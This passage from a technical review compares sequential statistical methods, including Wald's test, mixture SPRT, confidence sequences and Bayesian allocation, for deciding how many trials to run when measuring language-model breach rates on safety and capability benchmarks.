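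Pilditch validated optstop on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 items and 10 trials per item. The software ran all the planned trials and recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened and full runs on the same answers. Early stopping would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the average score changed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For scores that are either right or wrong, as breaches are, it would have removed between 59% and 84%. The nine comparisons pooled together showed no sign of bias from early stopping, although three were inconclusive individually.

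All nine used capability or writing benchmarks. The right-or-wrong scores came from mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, and the rest came from WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. None measured a breach rate. The lowest success rate was about 5%, and many safety items should have breach rates well below that.

In the case with the largest reduction in trials, the software would have stopped after 54 of 2,000, leaving at least 146 of the 200 items untested. Those 54 trials may be enough to estimate an average, but they give no verdict on the untested items, and even the full ten runs per item are too few for a verdict on each.

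When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Pilditch's optstop requires an interval five times narrower than usual. This is meant to give a rare success, such as a model completing a dangerous task once in 200 attempts, more chance to appear. The safeguard covers rare breaches only if the evaluator scores a breach as 1 and a clean trial as 0. With the opposite scoring, an item with few breaches has a rate near 100% and doesn't trigger it. None of the nine validation runs triggered the safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately.

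A narrow interval may contain the true rate less often than its label suggests. Given a prior and the data, the posterior doesn't depend on why the evaluator stopped, so Bayesians can look at results as often as they like. But how often the intervals contain the true rate over many evaluations depends on how well the statistical model fits. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals labelled 94% contained the true value about 80% of the time. Pilditch therefore describes the guarantee as applying to the interval's width.

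### Choosing which item to run next

An evaluator with a limited budget may want to know how many items exceed a limit without needing an error guarantee for each. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for this. The method chooses the next prompt after every answer, aiming to make the count as certain as possible.

The method uses each prompt's posterior to calculate the probability γ that the prompt's rate is above the limit. If the prompts are independent, the variance of the number of prompts above the limit is the sum of γ(1 − γ) over all prompts. A prompt contributes most when γ is near one half and almost nothing when it is near 0 or 1. The method estimates how much one more answer from each prompt would reduce this variance on average, then runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction.

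Suppose we want to count the items with breach rates above 10% and start from a uniform prior. Item A has had 10 clean trials and item B has had 27. The probability that the breach rate is above 10% is 31% for A and 5% for B. One more trial would lower the variance of the count by an average of 0.0108 for A and 0.0008 for B, so the method tests A next. An item with five breaches in ten trials is almost certainly above 10%, so the method would test it even later than B.

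GAIA is a benchmark of questions that an AI agent answers by searching the web. Kher and colleagues ran 27 of its questions with a small OpenAI model to find how many the agent answers correctly more than 90% of the time. A single run of each question gave 17 correct answers, but repeated runs showed that most likely six questions met the 90% threshold. Their method estimated this count to within half a question, on average, after about 8 runs per question, about 43% fewer than the roughly 14 needed when cycling through the questions in order.

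On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the method gained nothing. The target was the number of requests that the model refuses more than 95% of the time, equivalent to a breach rate below 5%. Kher and colleagues explain that the model refused most of the requests nearly every time, and that it takes many answers to be confident that a request's refusal rate exceeds 95%. The method therefore kept returning to this large group of almost always refused requests, much as a simple rotation does.

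A short calculation supports this explanation. With a uniform prior, a request needs 58 refusals in a row before the probability that its breach rate exceeds 5% falls to 5%. With a 20% limit, it needs only 13. When Kher and colleagues lowered the required refusal rate to 80% or less, testing stopped early on requests the model reliably refused, and the method saved between 54% and 84%.

A safety evaluator is likely to be in the unfavourable position, with a strict limit and a model that refuses nearly everything. The method also has no indifference region, so an item whose rate is almost exactly at the limit can use up many trials without it becoming any clearer which side the rate is on. Nor does the method set a target for missed breaches, so the evaluator can't say how often an item that seems acceptable will turn out to be unsafe. Its advantage is that the evaluator will have reasonable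 results for the whole set whenever the money runs out.

### Ville's inequality

Anytime-valid methods let evaluators stop testing whenever they like and still limit the probability of error. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of reforms in statistics, calls them the most technically novel development of the period.

They rest on a result named after the mathematician Jean Ville. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 coin, plays a fair game and plans to quit if she ever has 20. She can't expect to finish with more than 1 coin on average. If her chance of reaching 20 were above 1 in 20, her average would be above 1, so the chance can be at most 1 in 20. More generally, for any quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't rise on average,

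probability that it ever reaches 1/alpha ≤ alpha

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) presents Ville's inequality as a sequential version of Markov's inequality. Markov's inequality gives a limit for a single moment fixed in advance, and Ville's extends the same limit to all moments together, so it holds however often anyone checks the results.

The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is such a quantity when an item's breach rate is 5% or lower. An evaluator can therefore raise an alarm whenever the ratio reaches 20, and at most 5% of these acceptable items will ever cause one. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that this is Wald's test without the lower boundary.

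Removing the lower boundary also removes the verdict "below". Testing would continue on most acceptable items until the evaluator gave up, and the lack of an alarm would not show that an item is acceptable, since 21% of items with a 15% breach rate still have fewer than the three breaches required for an alarm after 27 trials. To pass items with a known error limit, the evaluator needs a second test that treats "15% or higher" as the null hypothesis. Running both tests at once gives Wald's test again, with boundaries at plus and minus ln 20.

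Wald's test keeps its error guarantee when a team watches the results as they come in, as long as the team gives a verdict only at a boundary. The guarantee fails if the team treats a score that has only come close to the lower boundary as a pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues are therefore too harsh on Wald's test when they say that neither it nor a fixed-sample plan remains valid if a team watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good.

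### Testing without a chosen alternative

Wald's test needs a p1, and a poor choice can be costly. With p1 at 15%, the score of an item at 7% drifts downwards, even though the item's rate is above the acceptable 5%. The mixture SPRT removes the need for a single p1 by averaging the likelihood ratio over many possible rates:

mixture ratio = average over p of [p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)] / [p0^k · (1 − p0)^(n − k)]

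The evaluator sets the weights in the average beforehand. If the true rate is p0, the expected value of each likelihood ratio after the next trial equals its current value. The same is true of the weighted average, so Ville's inequality still applies.

Suppose the weights are equal for all rates between 5% and 100%. Two breaches in the first two trials give a mixture ratio of 140, which is enough for an alarm, while Wald's test needs three breaches. The mixture is therefore quicker for an item with a very high breach rate. It is much slower for an item near 15%, because most of the weight is on rates that fit the results badly. If exactly 15% of trials are breaches, the mixture ratio reaches 20 after about 75 trials, and Wald's ratio after about 43. At an observed rate of 7%, the mixture eventually raises an alarm, after about 1,900 trials.

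Concentrating the weights on the rates an evaluator expects would reduce the delay, but choosing those weights brings back some of the guesswork that the mixture was meant to avoid.

### Intervals that hold at every moment

Checking the results repeatedly makes an ordinary 95% confidence interval unreliable, just as it does a significance test. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true rate.

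To build one, we calculate a mixture ratio for every possible rate m, with m in place of p0 and, this time, equal weights on all rates from 0% to 100%. We discard each m once its ratio reaches 20, and the remaining rates form the interval. We discard the true rate only if its own ratio reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that to 5%, however long the evaluation lasts.

After n trials without a breach, the ratio for m is 1/[(n + 1)(1 − m)^n]. With 27 clean trials, rates below 20.9% remain in the interval. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval would end at 12.8%, so allowing the evaluator to look at any time makes the interval considerably wider. An evaluator who passes an item once the whole interval is below 15% needs 42 clean trials, compared with 27 for Wald's test. However, the interval remains valid if the evaluator runs another hundred trials to see whether the rate is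 below 5%, or stops at trial 20 because the budget has run out.

Used like this, a confidence sequence restricts missed breaches, since at most 5% of items at 15% or above will ever pass. But the evaluator cannot control how long an item takes to get a verdict, and an item close to the limit may never get one.

### Recent anytime-valid methods for language models

An evaluator who favours phrasings that have already produced breaches does not measure an average rate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study what such a search can prove. Their first null hypothesis is that the system performs well enough on every group of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of use, 5% in their experiments. If this hypothesis is true, the auditor's bets cannot be profitable on average, whichever group the auditor chooses. A ratio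 of 20 is therefore strong evidence that the system performs too poorly on at least one such group, even when the auditor picks each case after seeing the last result.

Passing a system is harder, and requires rejecting a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's search will find a weak group within a set number of observations. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before reaching this number, no valid test can pass a sound system more often than it is allowed to pass a flawed one. A pass applies only to that particular audit unless the auditor would reliably find a weakness that exists. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, auditors with a fixed and poorly aimed plan often passed systems with a real weakness.

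In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 observations. Without that knowledge, the most successful method re-estimated the failure rate as results came in and divided its bets among different starting times, in case it was slow to find the weak group. The researchers also audited software that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category, and the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

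*CELEUS* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to estimate an average score over a fixed pool of questions. A cheaper model first predicts the score of every question. The method then evaluates the questions where the prediction seems least reliable and corrects the average for this uneven selection. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated questions than earlier methods. Each question has a single fixed score, so the method saves evaluations by skipping questions, not by running each one fewer times.

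To extend the result from the pool to all similar questions, *CELEUS* adds a margin that depends only on the size of the pool. If half of a 5% error allowance is assigned to this margin, it is about ±10 percentage points for 200 questions and ±2 points for 5,000. The extended interval would therefore be too wide to be very useful for a typical safety set, however many trials the evaluator ran.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the records of older models to predict which questions a new model would get right, then chose the questions expected to narrow a confidence sequence fastest. On some datasets, choosing questions at random worked better. One reason is that the predictions can be wrong. Another is that a selective rule gives some questions a very small chance of selection, and the correction for uneven selection multiplies their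 results by a large factor. To stay valid despite these swings, the method has to bet cautiously, so the interval shrinks more slowly. An evaluator should therefore compare any selective method with random choice before relying on it.

### Who uses Wald's test

No published safety benchmark seems to use Wald's test to set the number of trials for each item. Recent benchmarks fix the number in advance, often at a small value.

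*PASTABench* (2026) tests whether models can tell when to interrupt an unsafe agent. Its main results come from runs at temperature 0. As a check, it repeats the full set of 1,139 agent records eight times with seven models. Most of its measures varied by less than one percentage point between runs. This suggests that the averages are stable but reveals almost nothing about single items, because even if every one of the 1,139 results were an independent coin toss, the overall rate would have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points.

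*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) has 155 test cases for agents and repeats a subset three times with one agent, because repeating all of them would take far more runs. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks, reports how many of its attack scenarios fail as runs are added. This count cannot fall with more runs, so it depends on when the evaluator stops.

Nguyen and colleagues gave a model 50 harmful requests, 100 times each. Three automatic scoring methods found at least one breach for between 50% and 100% of the requests, while checking by hand found one for about 42%. A request with a breach rate of 1% has a 63% chance of at least one breach in 100 trials, so counting requests with at least one breach can't distinguish it from a request that breaches half the time.

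In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the usual record is a short series of failures. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what evaluators can conclude from such a record about an agent that can try many times. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten trials at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, evaluators can certify with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 step attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that limit for only 10 step attempts. Like the zero-failure plan, the method needs a preset number of clean trials. If the agent succeeds in a trial, the evaluator may have to leave the question unresolved.

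Published work with language models uses Wald's test for other purposes. Bhardwaj uses it to check whether a change has made an agent worse, and Bhardwaj and colleagues use it to certify that an agent is reliable. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses it to end debates between models. In a simulation, the test classified 98% of debates correctly after an average of 2.4 rounds, compared with 80% after 6.8 rounds for stopping at a fixed score.

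In the ConSol experiments, Lee and colleagues used Wald's test to stop sampling answers to mathematics and science questions once one answer clearly led. This took 64% to 89% fewer tokens than always drawing 40 answers. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points and in one case rose by 10, or three questions on a 30-question exam. A mixture version of the test took 57% to 89% fewer tokens.

ConSol's settings don't suit safety evaluations. Lee and colleagues set beta, the permitted chance of overlooking a dominant answer, close to 1 − alpha. Picking the verdict at random could achieve error rates of alpha and 1 − alpha without any data. With beta this high, both boundaries in Wald's formulas approach zero, so the test stops on very little evidence. The researchers accept this because the model usually gets questions without a dominant answer wrong anyway, and more samples would rarely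 help. In a safety evaluation, these settings would pass items that had barely been tested.

Habit may explain part of the gap. Most benchmarks report averages over many prompts, which are fairly stable with few repetitions. A fixed number of runs is also easy to schedule and makes models easy to compare. Wald's test is more attractive when a decision depends on individual items.

The table compares the rules, with error limits that assume independent trials and a correct judge:

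| Rule | Question answered | Inputs | Guarantee | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | Is this item's breach rate acceptable or unacceptable? | p0, p1, alpha, beta | Limits on both false alarms and missed breaches | Pass-or-fail verdicts on single items |
| Precision rule (optstop) | What is the rate? | Interval width, credibility level, priors, groups | A narrow interval, if the fallback rule doesn't end the sampling first | Describing performance on a task |
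| Bayesian allocation | How many items exceed a limit? | The limit, priors, total budget | None on error rates; gives a posterior for the count | Varied items and a small budget |
| Mixture SPRT with no lower boundary | Is the rate above p0? | p0, alpha, weights | Limit on false alarms at any stopping time, none on missed breaches | Looking for breaches with no fixed end |
| Confidence sequence | Which rates are still plausible? | Confidence level, weights | All the intervals contain the true rate with at least the stated probability | Monitoring an evaluation of unknown length |
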